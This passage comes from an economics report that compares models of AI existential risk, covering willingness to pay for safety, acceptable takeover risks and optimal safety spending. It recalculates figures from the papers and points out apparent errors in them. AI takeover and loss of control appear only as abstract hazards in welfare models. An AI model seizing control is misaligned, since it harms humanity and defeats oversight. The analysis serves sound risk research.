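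They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and later ones reduce the risk by less. In their example, engineered pathogens pose a 1% risk, and either safer research or better detection would halve it. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. The argument is plausible for pandemics, where people know roughly what the measures are. It is weaker for AI, since the work needed to make a very capable system safe might turn out to be expensive.

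Cost-benefit analysis can still include what people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

### Comparing whole futures

A growth model avoids the scaling problem because it calculates the utility of the payment directly. Growiec and Prettner imagine a person in a world with a safe AI, and work out how far her consumption would have to fall before she was no better off than in a world with a dangerous one. Let λ be the fraction of consumption she keeps. It solves

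∫ e^(−ρt) u(λC(t)) dt = W_risky,

and her willingness to pay is 1 − λ. She gives up this fraction every year, forever, starting at the takeover.

Logarithmic utility makes the equation easy to solve, because log(λC) = log λ + log C. Keeping only a fraction λ therefore changes her utility by the same amount, log λ, in every year. A constant change lasting forever is worth log λ/ρ, so the left-hand side is W_safe + log λ/ρ. Setting this equal to W_risky gives

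λ = exp(−ρ(W_safe − W_risky)).

In one example, growth is 30%, ρ is 3% and the risk of extinction at the moment of takeover is 10%. Consumption starts at about 47,000 times subsistence, as in the earlier thresholds. With log utility, W_safe = log(47,000)/ρ + g/ρ² = 358.6 + 333.3 = 691.9. The risk reduces this by a tenth, or 69.2, and multiplying that loss by ρ gives 2.076. So λ is e^(−2.076), or 0.125, and removing the risk is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, as Growiec and Prettner report.

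Both the March 2025 and April 2026 versions print the formula with W₀, welfare without a takeover, where W_safe should be. Their numbers require W_safe. With W₀, the same example would give a λ of about 1,500 (own calculation), which is impossible because λ is a fraction and can't exceed 1. The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula.

For a small risk, this method reduces to the standard calculation using the value of a statistical life. When p is a one-off risk, the exponent is p × ρW_safe. With log utility, ρW_safe is the average value of a year of life over the whole discounted future, measured in years of consumption. Here it is 20.8, of which about 10.8 is the value at the takeover and the rest comes from growth. Removing a 0.01% risk is therefore worth 0.2% of consumption a year, whether we use the exact formula or simply multiply the risk by 20.8. For a 10% risk, the exact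 formula gives 87.5%, while multiplying would give 208%.

The table shows the payments that Growiec and Prettner report for 30% growth, ρ = 3% and γ = 1. The delays in the last column are this report's calculations.

| Risk removed | Yearly payment, share of consumption | Equivalent delay in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% | 8.4 years |
| 10% immediately | 87.5% | 6.9 years |
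| 10% immediately, then 10% after 50 years | 93.9% | 9.3 years |
| 1% immediately, then 1% after 50 years | 25% | 1.0 year |
| Hazard rising with the log of consumption | 99.99% | 31 years |

They use only γ = 1 because a more risk-averse planner would give up almost all her consumption or refuse the takeover. They therefore regard these payments as lower bounds.

Certain extinction in a century is a slightly greater expected loss than a 10% chance of extinction now. The years after the first hundred have only 5% of the total discount weight, but people are so rich by then that those years account for 12% of the value of the future (own calculation).

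The 99.99% in the last row is less informative than it looks, because Growiec and Prettner set this hazard at the highest level the planner would accept. The payment therefore equals the entire benefit of moving from 1.75% growth to a safe 30%. Any other risk set at the highest level the planner would accept, such as a 45% chance of immediate extinction, would produce the same payment.

Another of their figures is probably ten times too high. They report a payment of 1% for removing a hazard that never exceeds 0.0001% a year, but the formula gives at most 0.1%. A payment of 1% would fit a maximum hazard of about 0.001% a year (own calculation).

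### What giving up 87.5% would mean

At 30% annual growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so a person who gives up 87.5% of her consumption every year is only about seven years behind the path she would otherwise have followed. An American who consumes $56,000 a year would fall to $7,000 at first, return to $56,000 after about seven years, and reach about 50 times her original level after twenty.

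A real delay would be easier to bear because people would keep living as they do now in the meantime. If postponing the takeover removed the 10% risk, and growth continued at its ordinary rate of 1.75% until then, the same planner would wait up to 8.3 years (own calculation).

This also explains how the same planner can accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction in exchange for 30% growth, yet pay 87.5% of her consumption to remove a 10% risk. She accepts the 45% risk because her alternative is a world without the growth explosion. In the second case she already has the growth and is paying to make sure she survives to enjoy it. Fast growth makes the future worth more to her and any given fraction of consumption easier to give up.

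Growiec and Prettner use consumption in 2023 to convert the 92% into 64% of American GDP, or $17.3 trillion. The payments are hard to compare with present budgets because people in the model start paying at the takeover, out of incomes that grow by 30% a year. People whose incomes grow by less than 2% a year would need more than a century to recover from the same cut (own calculation).

All these figures are what people would pay to remove the stated risk completely and with certainty. They don't depend on whether any research programme could remove it or what the programme would cost. If people could only halve the 10% risk, they would give up at most 66% of consumption. If research had a one-in-ten chance of removing the risk and people had to pay whether or not it worked, they would give up at most 20% (own calculation).

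## How do the value of life, growth and patience change the answers?

With γ = 2, Growiec and Prettner put the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction at 0.001%, while Jones puts it at several percent. Most of this gap comes from their different assumptions about the level of consumption at which life has no value. The recalculated figures below are this report's own, based on the formulas from the two papers.

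### Where utility is zero

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption so that 1 means bare survival, and utility is zero at that level. Their published thresholds then fit only one starting level of consumption. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and ρ = 3%, the acceptable immediate risk is

p* = 1 − (log C₀ + 0.58)/(log C₀ + 10),

where C₀ is consumption at the takeover. To get the published 45.4%, log C₀ has to be 10.76, which makes C₀ about 47,000. The same number reproduces their thresholds for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.

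The figure of 47,000 is hard to believe as a multiple of the cost of bare survival. If survival costs $500 a year, a person at that level spends $23.5 million a year. But $47,000 is an ordinary yearly income in a rich country, so the program probably uses dollars without dividing them by the cost of survival. Readers can check this in the replication files that Growiec and Prettner published in May 2026.

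The division is well justified because it keeps life from ever counting as worse than death and makes utility independent of the units of measurement. Without it, measuring the same income in cents would give 4.7 million and lower the acceptable risk with γ = 2 by another factor of a hundred.

The starting level of consumption, C₀, also determines v, the value of a year of life in years of current consumption. With utility set to zero at C = 1, v is log C₀ for γ = 1 and C₀ − 1 for γ = 2. At C₀ = 47,000, a year of life is worth 10.8 years of consumption if γ = 1, 432 if γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 if γ = 2. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $430,000, $17 million and $1.9 billion.

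Jones instead starts from what people pay for safety. He values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times yearly consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6. If the 40 years are discounted at 3%, they count as 23, and each is worth $430,000. Depending on whether the years are discounted and where yearly consumption falls between $40,000 and $56,000, v could be between about 4.5 and 11.

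Growiec and Prettner's value for γ = 1 is inside this range, but their values for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 are far outside it. The April 2026 revision varies risk aversion, growth and patience, but all its tables are consistent with the same starting consumption.

### The thresholds with v = 6

For γ = 2, Jones's utility function is u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Today's utility is 6, and so is v. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and welfare is

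W₀ = 7/0.03 − 1/(0.03 + 0.0175) = 233.3 − 21.1 = 212.3.

After a safe takeover, it grows by 30% a year:

W_safe = 7/0.03 − 1/(0.03 + 0.30) = 233.3 − 3.0 = 230.3.

Faster growth therefore adds 18.0 to welfare, and the planner risks 230.3 to get it. The highest risk she accepts is 18.0/230.3, or 7.8%.

Growiec and Prettner's function for γ = 2 is 1 − 1/C. Multiplying it by 47,000, which doesn't affect any decision, gives u = 47,000 − 1/c, where c = C/47,000. This is the earlier function with 47,000 in place of the 7. Faster growth still adds 18.0, but the planner now stands to lose about 1.57 million, so she accepts a risk of only 0.001%. The two calculations put the same value on growth and differ only in how much people lose when they die.

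| γ | v in the published results | Immediate risk, published | Immediate risk, v = 6 | Date of certain extinction, published | Date of certain extinction, v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% | 42 years | 34 years |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% | 196 years | 63 years |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% | 379 years | 85 years |

When v is between 4.5 and 11, the acceptable immediate risk is 45% to 65% for γ = 1, 10% to 20% for γ = 1.5, and 4.5% to 10% for γ = 2. Risk aversion still matters a lot, but it no longer changes the answer by a factor of 40,000.

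Growiec and Prettner conclude that a realistically risk-averse planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was "almost" completely safe. This conclusion follows from their very high values of life. At v = 6, the same planner would still refuse a takeover with a one-in-five chance of immediate extinction, but might accept a one-in-twenty chance.

Setting v to 6 causes a different problem. With γ = 2, utility is zero at a seventh of today's average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so the formula treats anyone who consumes less as worse off than dead. That includes much of the world today and the average American of 1870. The thresholds in the table aren't affected, because consumption in them starts at the American average and only rises. But a planner for the whole world couldn't use the formula as it stands.

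We can choose γ so that utility is zero at bare survival and v is still 6. If survival costs $500 a year and people consume $40,000, γ has to be about 1.14, and the acceptable immediate risk is 36%. If survival costs $1,000, γ is about 1.25 and the acceptable risk is 27%. Growiec and Prettner note that empirical estimates of γ tend to be above 1. Both values are, but they are well below the γ = 2 that many economists use. A function with a single γ probably can't describe both very poor and very rich people.

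### Why faster growth raises both the risk and the payment

The payments change much less than the thresholds when v is 6. The table shows the share of consumption a person would give up every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, at ρ = 3%.

| γ | 30% growth | 1.75% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |

The published figure for γ = 1 and 30% growth is 87.5%. At Growiec and Prettner's starting level and γ = 2, the formula gives 99.998%. Paying that much would leave a person 9% below the level needed to survive for the first four months, so she would starve before growth could raise her above it. With v = 6, the payment is still large, but she would survive it.

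Even if AI never raised growth, removing a 10% risk of extinction would be worth about half of consumption (right-hand column). The large payments come mainly from the size of the risk and the value of life.

Faster growth widens the gap between a safe takeover and ordinary growth, so people accept more risk to get a safe takeover. Faster growth also makes them pay more to remove the risk once the takeover is certain.

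The reason the payment rises with growth depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, giving up half of consumption forever lowers welfare by 23.1 units at any growth rate. But the expected loss from the 10% risk rises from 21.9 to 53.3 when growth is 30% instead of 1.75%, so she pays more.

With γ = 2, utility is already close to its ceiling, so the expected loss is only slightly higher with fast growth (23.0) than with ordinary growth (21.2). A person still pays more under fast growth, because giving up half of her consumption lowers her utility by 3.0 instead of 21.1. Her income rises by 30% a year, so she soon has plenty left.

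Growth affects the acceptable risk much more if utility has no upper limit. With γ = 1 and v = 6, raising growth after the takeover from 5% to 40% raises the acceptable risk from 14% to 66%. With γ = 2, the same increase in growth raises it from 3.9% to 8.1%, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 9%.

The acceptable risk of a takeover also depends on how fast the economy could grow without one. If AI that people still controlled could deliver 5% growth instead of 1.75%, the acceptable risk would fall from 59% to 52% with γ = 1, and from 7.8% to 4.1% with γ = 2. Assuming that fast growth requires a takeover therefore about doubles the risk that a cautious planner (γ = 2) would accept.

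### Patience matters most when extinction comes late

With constant utility, certain extinction in 100 years destroys 5% of the value of the future at a discount rate of ρ = 3% and 82% at ρ = 0.2%. The share lost to an immediate risk is the same at both rates.

The thresholds show the difference. They are again for v = 6 and 30% growth.

| ρ | Immediate risk, γ = 1 | Immediate risk, γ = 2 | Extinction date, γ = 1 | Extinction date, γ = 2 |
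|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 91% | 1.4% | 238 years | 2,145 years |
| 1% | 78% | 4.8% | 70 years | 305 years |
| 3% | 59% | 7.8% | 34 years | 85 years |
| 5% | 47% | 8.7% | 25 years | 49 years |

Over this range of discount rates, the acceptable immediate risk changes by a factor of two with γ = 1 and six with γ = 2. The acceptable extinction date changes by a factor of about 10 with γ = 1 and 44 with γ = 2.

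With γ = 2 and ρ = 3%, the planner accepts certain extinction once the years after it carry less than about 8% of the total weight, which happens after 85 years. At ρ = 0.2%, growth is worth less to her, so her threshold falls to about 1.4%. The weights also shrink fifteen times more slowly, so she takes much longer to reach that threshold.

Payments follow the same pattern. With γ = 1 and 30% growth, people would pay 70% of consumption to remove a 10% immediate risk at ρ = 5%, 80% at 3% and 97% at 1%. To prevent certain extinction in 100 years, they would pay only 25% at ρ = 5%, but 90% at 3% and practically everything at 1%. An estimate for a delayed catastrophe is therefore of little use without its discount rate.

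Growiec and Prettner note that when the discount rate ρ is zero, a future without extinction has infinite value, while one that ends on any date has only finite value, so no amount of growth could justify certain extinction, even a million years from now.

### Population growth and other dangers

Growiec and Prettner count average wellbeing in their main calculations, so they discount at ρ rather than ρ − n, where n is population growth. For views between average and total wellbeing, they use ρ − νn, with ν between 0 and 1.

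If the population grows by 1% a year, a planner with ρ = 3% who counts everyone decides as if ρ were 2%. With v = 6 and γ = 2, the immediate risk she accepts falls from 7.8% to 6.8%, and the earliest extinction date she accepts moves from 85 to 135 years away. With γ = 1, the risk rises from 59% to 67% and the date moves from 34 to 44 years away.

The adjustment doesn't work at the lowest ρ in their range, 0.2%. If the population grows by 1% a year forever, the effective rate is then negative and total wellbeing is infinite with or without AI. A planner who counts everyone needs a higher ρ or a population that eventually stops growing.

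Dangers unrelated to AI enter with the opposite sign, as ρ + m. Growiec and Prettner suggest that nuclear and biological weapons shorten humanity's expected future by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude compared with natural dangers alone. The background hazard is then at most about 0.03% a year. Adding it to a 3% discount rate leaves the acceptable risk at 7.8% when γ = 2.

Both adjustments are valid only if the takeover doesn't change n or m. Suppose the population grows by half a percentage point a year after a successful takeover and not at all without one. The discount rate is then 2.5% with the takeover and 3% without it, and the acceptable immediate risk with γ = 2 rises from 7.8% to 23%. If the population grew by half a point a year in both cases, the acceptable risk would be 7.4%. Jones's high thresholds for AI that halves the death rate also come from a change in only one of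 the two cases being compared.

Growiec and Prettner mention that ρ might fall towards zero if medicine greatly extended life. If a takeover were the only way to get that medicine, their thresholds would be much too low.

Other dangers also reduce the value of making AI safe. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, concludes that a greater threat of extinction reduces people's incentive to invest in avoiding it. This can happen in the welfare formula because other hazards shorten the expected future. With constant utility u, a background hazard of 1% a year reduces the value of removing a one-off AI risk by a quarter at ρ = 3% and by five sixths at ρ = 0.2%.

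The same logic applies to a single hazard that people reduce in steps. At ρ = 3%, cutting it from 2% a year to 1% adds 5u to welfare, and cutting it from 1% to zero adds 8.3u. The last step is worth the most because it protects a longer future. A society facing many dangers may therefore see little point in dealing with any one of them, even though dealing with all of them would be worth a lot.

### Which assumptions matter most

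Even without extreme values of life, risk aversion has a large effect. Growiec and Prettner suggest that γ = 1 might describe humanity's collective behaviour better than most people's attitudes to risk would. The leaders of a few AI companies may make the decision, and their past success suggests that they are less risk averse than average. Competition may also push them to take the gamble. These are good reasons to expect risky decisions, but they don't show that a benevolent planner should use γ = 1, since she must decide what is best for everyone.

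The table below starts from γ = 2, v = 6, ρ = 3%, and growth of 30% with a takeover and 1.75% without one. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts an immediate risk of 7.8% or certain extinction after 85 years, and would pay 88% of consumption to remove a 10% immediate risk. Each row changes one assumption, and the rows are ordered by their effect on the acceptable immediate risk, largest first. If they were ordered by their effect on late extinction, the discount rate would come first. With γ = 1, the growth rate after the takeover would come first in the table, because v would then differ by less than a factor of two between the two papers.

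| Assumption changed | Acceptable immediate risk | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Payment to remove a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life: 47,000 instead of 6 | 0.001% | 379 years | 99.998% |
| Risk aversion: γ = 1 instead of 2 | 59% | 34 years | 80% |
| Discount rate: from 0.2% to 5% | 1.4% to 8.7% | 2,145 to 49 years | 99% to 83% |
| Population growth: 0.5% a year, only after a takeover | 23% | 59 years | 90% |
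| Value of a year of life: from 4.5 to 11 | 10% to 4.5% | 77 to 103 years | 86% to 93% |
| Growth after the takeover: from 5% to 40% | 3.9% to 8.1% | 110 to 84 years | 64% to 91% |
| Growth without a takeover: 5% instead of 1.75% | 4.1% | 107 years | 88% |
| Population growth: 1% a year in both cases | 6.8% | 135 years | 92% |
| Background hazard: 0.03% a year in both cases | 7.8% | 84 years | 88% |

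## How much should be spent, given what safety research can achieve?

The payments in the last two sections are for removing a risk completely. Safety research may remove only part of a risk, and each extra dollar probably removes less than the one before. Spending is optimal when one more dollar on safety brings one dollar's worth of benefit.

In the same 2025 paper that values the removal of a 1% risk at $100,000 a person, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk can be justified in most of his scenarios, even if only people now alive count. His baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. But the formula behind these results seems to count only one year's cost instead of ten. With the full cost, his baseline doesn't justify any spending, although a larger risk would.

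### How spending lowers the risk

In Jones's model, a person lives through a dangerous period of T years, and humanity either dies out or survives at the end of it. Her yearly income is 1. During the period she spends a share s of it on safety each year and consumes the rest. If humanity survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which has a discounted value of V. Jones has her choose s to maximise

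u(1 − s) + [1 − p(s)]V,

where p(s) is the one-off risk of extinction, which Jones writes as δ. It covers both people who misuse AI, for instance to design a virus, and a superintelligent AI that kills people itself. His formula for it amounts to

p(s) = p₀[1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. The exponent sT is total spending, in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. If ξ is 50%, the first year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, the second removes a quarter and the third an eighth. No amount of spending brings the risk below (1 − φ)p₀.

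At the optimum, the utility she loses by spending a little more equals the fall in risk multiplied by the value of her remaining life:

u′(1 − s) = −p′(s)V.

Jones also rearranges this condition into a rule of thumb:

s/(1 − s) = η × p × (value of remaining life in years of consumption).

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible lower bound for η. At that value, with a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the rule gives spending of 1.8% of GDP.

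### Jones's baseline and scenarios

The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove up to half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The dangerous period lasts ten years, risk aversion γ is 2, and people discount the future at 1% a year.

Jones values 40 remaining years of life at $10 million, so the 30 years left when the danger arrives are worth $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 122 times a year's consumption. The removable risk is 0.5%, so removing all of it is worth 0.5% of 122, or 61% of one year's GDP.

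With these numbers, the condition for the optimum is

1/(1 − s)² = 4.23 × 0.5^(10s).

At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so spending seems well worthwhile. The two sides are equal, at about 1.41, when s is 15.8%. Society would then spend 1.58 years of GDP over the decade, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The table gives Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time.

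| Scenario | Yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk | Share of removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
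| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

In the last row, Jones counts as many future people as there are people today. He values each future person's life at twice the $10 million, because all of it is still ahead of them.

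He then runs 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range in which all values are equally likely. The initial risk is between 0% and 2%, and the removable share is between 0% and 100%. Spending a year's GDP eliminates between 0% and 99% of the removable risk. A life is worth between $5 million and $15 million, and the danger arrives after 5 to 20 years.

| | Risk up to 2% | Risk up to 2%, one future generation counts | Risk up to 10% |
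|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with spending of at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs with no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The numbers above are from Jones's March 2025 draft, and those that also appear in his January 2025 draft are the same there. His wording became more cautious between the two drafts. In January he wrote that it "is optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios, and in March that this much "can be justified". The March draft also added the figures for remaining risk. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), repeats the 1% claim in the abstract and widens the period of danger from the next decade to "the next decade or two".

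### Counting the cost in every year

The baseline result can't be an optimum. With Jones's utility function, a person would pay at most 5.8% of consumption a year for ten years to eliminate all of the removable risk, but in the baseline she pays 15.8% a year to eliminate two thirds of it (own calculation).

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The value of her remaining life, 122, is in years of consumption. She gives up part of her consumption in each of ten years, but u(1 − s) enters the formula only once, as if she paid for a single year. The effect of the spending, by contrast, builds up over all ten. Multiplying u(1 − s) by ten corrects this and changes the condition to

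10/(1 − s)² = 4.23 × 0.5^(10s).

Now the left side is larger even at zero spending. The first dollar spent on safety brings only 42 cents of benefit, so the best choice is to spend nothing. A rougher calculation gives the same answer. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk, but removing all of it is worth only 61% of a year's GDP.

With the same correction, spending is worthwhile in only one of Jones's other scenarios, the one that counts one future generation. In that scenario, the first dollar brings $1.55 of benefit and optimal spending is 4.9% of GDP, compared with 29.5% without the correction. In the next best scenario, spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, and the first dollar brings 98 cents of benefit. In the simulations, the correction raises the share of runs with no spending from 33% to about 85%. The corrected share is about 55% if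 a future generation counts and about half if the risk can be as high as 10% (own calculations).

The correction also lowers the rule of thumb. A total of 1.8% of GDP comes to 0.18% a year if people pay over ten years, or 0.09% a year if they pay over twenty.

But a larger risk would again justify large spending. When the dangerous period is ten years, a risk ten times as high exactly offsets the missing factor of ten. Jones's 15.8% of GDP is therefore correct for an initial risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. With his other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4% and reaches 1% of GDP at about 2.6%.

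Jones chose a 1% risk as a conservative figure. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates can still accept his conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP. To reach the same conclusion, someone who thinks the risk is 1% needs either some concern for future generations or a more optimistic view of safety research.

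### Why optimal spending is below willingness to pay

In the corrected model with an initial risk of 10%, a person would give up 55% of her consumption every year for a decade to remove the whole risk. Spending can remove only half of it, and she would give up 38% to remove that half. The optimal amount to spend is 15.8% (own calculation).

Diminishing returns explain the gap between 38% and 15.8%. At the optimum, society has eliminated two thirds of the removable risk, lowering total risk from 10% to 6.7%. Raising spending to 25% of GDP would lower the risk by only another 0.8 percentage points, and the utility lost to the extra spending would be about one and a half times the utility gained from that reduction.

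People should also spend less on research if something else reduces the risk more cheaply. Jones's model has no alternative to research, but governments can restrict access to dangerous models or make developers wait. A delay can be worthwhile if safety improves with time, as in Houlden's model. It can also be better than spending more on research if the extra money would only hire less suitable researchers.

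Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would both raise money and slow AI development, so its benefit wouldn't depend only on what the research achieves.

### What does a research dollar achieve?

Jones has no measurement of how effective safety spending is. He assumes a baseline effectiveness of 50% for spending a year's GDP, and a range from 0% to 99% in the simulations. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

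Even the most optimistic value in his range makes safety research very expensive. A year of American GDP is about $28 trillion, and if spending that much eliminates 99% of the removable risk, spending $28 billion eliminates less than 0.5% of it. The simulations therefore leave out the possibility that tens of billions of dollars would eliminate most of this risk.

The next table uses the corrected model with Jones's baseline risk of 1%, half of it removable, and varies the cost of research over a much wider range (own calculations).

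| Cost of halving the removable risk | Optimal spending, share of GDP | Optimal spending per year | Share of removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28 trillion | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| $2.8 trillion | 2.0% | $570 billion | 75% |
| $280 billion | 0.5% | $150 billion | 98% |
| $28 billion | 0.09% | $24 billion | 99.8% |

Optimal spending is highest when research is moderately expensive, because research that achieves very little for the money is not worth funding, and very effective research needs only a modest budget. At a 1% risk, the optimum is at most about 2.2% of GDP, however effective the research is. It exceeds 1% of GDP only if halving the removable risk costs between roughly $0.7 trillion and $9.5 trillion.

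A low optimal budget can therefore mean either that safety research is nearly useless or that it is so effective that little spending is needed. In the bottom row, spending $24 billion a year would eliminate nearly all the removable risk. Not spending it would be a much worse mistake than not spending the $570 billion in the second row, because people would lose more safety for each dollar saved.

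The shape of the formula also matters. In Jones's exponential version, the first dollar is only slightly more productive than the second, so spending nothing can be the best choice. His rule of thumb, with a fixed elasticity of 0.01, makes the first dollars extremely productive because going from almost nothing to a small budget is a huge percentage increase. At a 1% risk, the corrected rule gives optimal spending of about $25 billion to $50 billion a year, while the exponential formula gives zero. Early work in a neglected field may well be unusually productive, but for AI safety this is also a guess.

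In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley set a much lower bar for success. Their $10 billion for AI has to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, $10 billion would fall short, lowering the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 800,000. If it lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000, it would save 33,000 American lives on average, worth $330 billion at $10 million each (own calculations). The case for spending a first $10 billion depends on which of these reductions is closer to the truth, and neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley have data that could settle it.

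### Safety research as a share of computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the October 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, approaches the problem through computing power, or compute. At the start, an AI company uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% to make them safe and 45% to serve customers. Gan asks how much more should go to safety and whether it should come from capability research or from serving customers.

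The scenario covers 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of losing control over AI is 75%. Gan's extinction hazard, which strictly is a hazard of losing control, is

m = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. The first term in brackets is the state risk and the second is the step risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks by the same proportion.

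Knowledge grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½√(s/5%)],

where s is now the share of compute that goes to safety. At the usual 5%, the bracket equals 1, and σ is the amount of knowledge gained in a month. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because companies also learn from studying the models they already run. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% therefore makes knowledge grow only about a fifth faster.

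**Fitting the productivity of safety research.** The AI Futures Project estimated that a safety-case regime, in which developers must make a documented argument that their systems are safe, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of an initial 12-month pause, during which capability and compute stay constant while safety research continues at its usual share. He then chooses σ so that the pause lowers the probability to 40%.

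A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and 40% to 0.51. A small part of the 0.51 comes from state risk during the pause. The rest implies that a year of safety research cuts all later hazard by 64%, which makes σ 0.086 a month. At that rate, ordinary safety research halves the remaining hazard every eight months (own calculation).

Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If safety research gets a constant share of compute, that share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If the company can vary the share over time, the probability falls to 51.0%. The best plan he finds puts more than a third of compute into safety at first and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Early research is better because its results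 protect people for the rest of the period and because customers lose less while models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

Taking compute from capability research also delays the final model, by 0.11 months for each percentage point. This gives safety researchers more time but prolongs state risk. In the baseline, the same amount of compute reduces the hazard by 25% more when taken from capability research than when taken from customers. However, the delay makes customers wait longer for the better model and for the compute that its completion will free.

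If customers could use less than 63.5% of all compute once the final model exists, it is cheaper to get extra safety by slowing capability research than by diverting resources from consumption. If they could use more, they should pay for the extra safety themselves. Jones's model doesn't include the option of slowing capability research.

With larger budgets, it is worth slowing capability research as well. If customers can lose up to 69% of their services and could use all the compute that completion frees, the best plan Gan finds lowers the probability of catastrophe to 21%, compared with 30% if capability research continues at full speed.

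### How much rests on the fitted number?

Gan also tries other judgements about the pause, keeping the full-speed probability at 75% and the same service budget.

| Probability of catastrophe after the pause | Fitted σ per month | Result with a constant safety share | Result with the best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.117 | 51.7% | 43.2% |
| 40% | 0.086 | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 50% | 0.060 | 62.9% | 58.1% |

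Nearly tripling the safety share at a constant rate lowers the probability by between 12 and 23 percentage points, depending on the judgement. The reduction is smaller if the underlying danger stays fixed and safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. At half the productivity, the probability at full speed is 93.5%, and raising the safety share to 14.5% lowers it only to 88.4%. At a quarter of the productivity, the same increase lowers it from 97.9% to 96.8%.

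The choice of who should pay is less sensitive to the fit, since the 63.5% threshold stays between 62.0% and 64.5% for the three judgements in the table. The threshold depends much more on how quickly customers' benefit from extra service diminishes, and Gan gets values from 36.5% to 240% for the main alternatives he tries.

More fundamentally, Gan's fit attributes the whole fall from 75% to 40% to a year's research, which probably makes research look more productive than the original judgement implies. A safety-case regime could lower the risk even if researchers learned nothing new, by stopping companies from deploying models they can't show to be safe. Gan says that matching the 40% doesn't validate his assumptions about the hazard or the returns to safety compute.

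Gan finds that a company can choose a good constant allocation without knowing how productive safety research is. In ten of the thirteen versions of safety technology he tests, a plan fixed in advance does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge, at most 0.28 percentage points worse. In the other three, safety work also makes AI more capable, and the loss can be several percentage points. This is useful for a company with a fixed safety budget, but it doesn't help decide how large the budget should be. Gan takes the limit on customers' losses as given, whereas Jones tries to derive spending from the value of its benefit.

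In rough dollar terms, safety spending is far more effective in Gan's model than in Jones's. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, citing the registration statement it filed to sell shares to the public. If a company started at that rate and its compute spending doubled every six months, as compute does in Gan's scenario, the extra safety compute over 18 months would cost about $11 billion. In his model, this extra compute cuts the cumulative hazard by 38%. In Jones's baseline, $28 trillion cuts the risk by 25% (own calculation).

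Some of this gap is reasonable. Gan's scenario begins when AI can already do much of the research, and his $11 billion leaves out salaries and other companies. But these differences can hardly explain a factor of more than 2,000. Both numbers ultimately come from judgement.

### What AI companies spend now

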